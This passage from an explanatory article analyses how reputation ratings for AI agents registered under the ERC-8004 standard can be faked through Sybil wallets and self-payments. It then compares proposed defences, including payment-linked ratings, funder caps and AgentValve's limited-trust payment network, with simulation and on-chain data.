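Transfers of ERC-8004 tokens between wallets are public, unlike the changes of ownership in Tadelis's first model, so a careful customer could ignore ratings from before the last transfer. But many transfers are innocent. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and passed 6,909 of them to other wallets, which looks like a company handing out identities to its users.

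A seller can also hide the sale by giving the buyer the secret key to the wallet that holds the token. The ledger then shows no transfer, but the buyer has to trust the seller not to keep a copy of the key. Few people would pay much for a real record now, when a fake rating costs a fraction of a cent. Trading old identities would become more attractive if ratings were harder to fake.

### Leaving the filtering to users

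The standard's designers warn in the draft on Ethereum's site that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and they never claimed that the plain average measures trust. In the draft, they describe the protocol's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, and they expect others to build services for deciding which reviewers to believe.

This division of labor is reasonable because whoever chose the rules for a built-in filter would have power over every agent in the registry. With public data, customers can pick a filter they trust and change it if it fails.

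Customers have few filters to choose from so far. Xiong and colleagues mention Helixa, which ignores the raw average and calculates its own score out of 100, but this helps only customers who use Helixa. No filter can supply missing evidence. If the flags are right, removing fake ratings would leave nearly seven in eight rated agents on Base with no record, though customers would at least know that these agents were unproven.

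### Tying ratings to payments

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verifiable payment or completed task. If that is too strict at first, the registry could report ratings with and without evidence separately. Linking ratings to evidence would make fakes more expensive, but a cheat could still pay its own agent and keep most of the money. With a 1 percent fee, a fake $400 sale would cost $4. If the registry gave larger payments more weight, a cheat who faked a larger sale would still lose only 1 percent of it.

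The researchers suggest verifying a payment by checking that it went to the rated agent's registered wallet before the customer posted the rating. None of the 668 payments into escrow would pass this check. The escrow account later sends the money to a different address, and the deposit doesn't identify the job. The best-documented ratings in the data would therefore count as unverified unless the registry could recognize each escrow service.

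Developers discuss similar problems in the standard's forum thread, *ERC-8004*. One works with companies that keep their money with a regulated custodian. The custodian signs the payments with its key, so a company's record builds up under that key and stays behind if the company changes custodians.

Another developer promotes AgentBond, which would require deposits from agents and calculate their reputation from completed jobs, slashed deposits and disputes. A cheat could fake a record here too by hiring its own agent, although the developer argues that faking is impossible because every entry is a real transaction. The deposit is more useful than the reputation score, provided that someone can judge disputes fairly.

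### Caps on funders and lasting penalties

Xiong and colleagues also propose limiting the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder. This cap would have sharply reduced the weight of the 20 wallets on BNB Chain, but exchanges would be a problem for it, as they are for the flags. Thousands of honest customers would share one limit if the cap applied to exchanges, and a cheat could fund each new wallet with a separate withdrawal if it didn't.

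*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's registrations on different blockchains to one main identity. Any penalty would stay on that identity, even if the owner later unlinked the registration where the agent was penalized. The owner could still escape the penalty by starting a new main identity.

### Limiting how far trust can spread

*AgentValve* proposes a payment system that replaces the public score with personal trust. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it has dealt with. A payment goes through only if links with enough unused trust connect the buyer to the seller.

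Suppose Ann trusts Ben for $50, Ben trusts a translator for $30, and Ann has never met the translator. She can pay the translator up to $30. When she does, the system sets aside $30 on both links so that no other payment can rely on the same trust. What happens next depends on her rating:

| | Ann trusts Ben | Ben trusts the translator | Ann trusts the translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $50 | $30 | $0 |
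| After a good rating | $50 | $30 | $30 |
| After a neutral rating, or none by the deadline | $50 | $30 | $0 |
| After a bad rating | $20 | $0 | $0 |

If the translator is one of 10,000 identities with the same dishonest owner, they can declare unlimited trust in each other, but it makes no difference to Ann. Every payment from an honest agent to the group has to cross a link from an honest agent to one of those identities. If those links add up to $30, honest agents can have at most $30 at risk at any one time.

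The researchers confirmed this by adding up to 10,000 false identities to a simulated market. The amount at risk stayed at the limit, but it rose 10,000-fold under two scoring rules that counted everyone's ratings. Because the limit follows from how the system works, the simulation mainly tests whether the software is correct.

New sellers start with no trust, but they can buy it from TrustRoots, participants the system's founders have designated as honest, for a nonrefundable fee equal to the trust they receive. A cheat that pays $10 for $10 of trust and then steals $10 gains nothing. It can do better by first completing an honest $400 job, because a satisfied customer then trusts it for another $400. The system also depends on someone choosing honest TrustRoots, so Douceur's conclusion that open systems need some trusted authority to rule out Sybil attacks still applies.

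### Payments that the limit blocks

The system protects buyers by blocking payments, and today it would block most payments between strangers. The researchers built a trust network from 12,527 real payments between owners of registered agents on Ethereum, treating each payment as a satisfied purchase. The network included 1,055 owners, but chains of trust connected only 1.8 percent of possible buyer-seller pairs.

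They then tried 100 payments between connected pairs, none larger than about $12. Half went through when each payment could use up to eight chains of up to ten links, but only 13 did when each was limited to one chain of at most two links.

Repeat customers would have less trouble, and 87 percent of the real payments followed an earlier one between the same two owners. A busier market might also be better connected. In artificial networks where every agent trusted six others, nearly all payments succeeded under the looser limits.

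A dishonest buyer can also cause harm, because a bad rating destroys trust between the honest agents along the chain. With chains of up to six links, the buyer could destroy as much as $5 of trust for every $1 it had paid to honest sellers. It could also tie up trust by repeatedly making a payment and letting the deadline pass.

A payment over one direct link costs about 4 to 21 cents in fees on Ethereum, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. That fee hardly matters for a $400 translation, but it would be large relative to many of the small payments that agents now make.

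The most serious gap is that the limit applies to losses at one moment, not to losses over time. If a buyer hasn't complained by the deadline, the system restores the trust. Someone who discovers weeks later that a translated manual is full of errors may be too late, and the seller could meanwhile have used the same trust to cheat other customers. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to complain, but it would also tie up honest agents' trust for longer.
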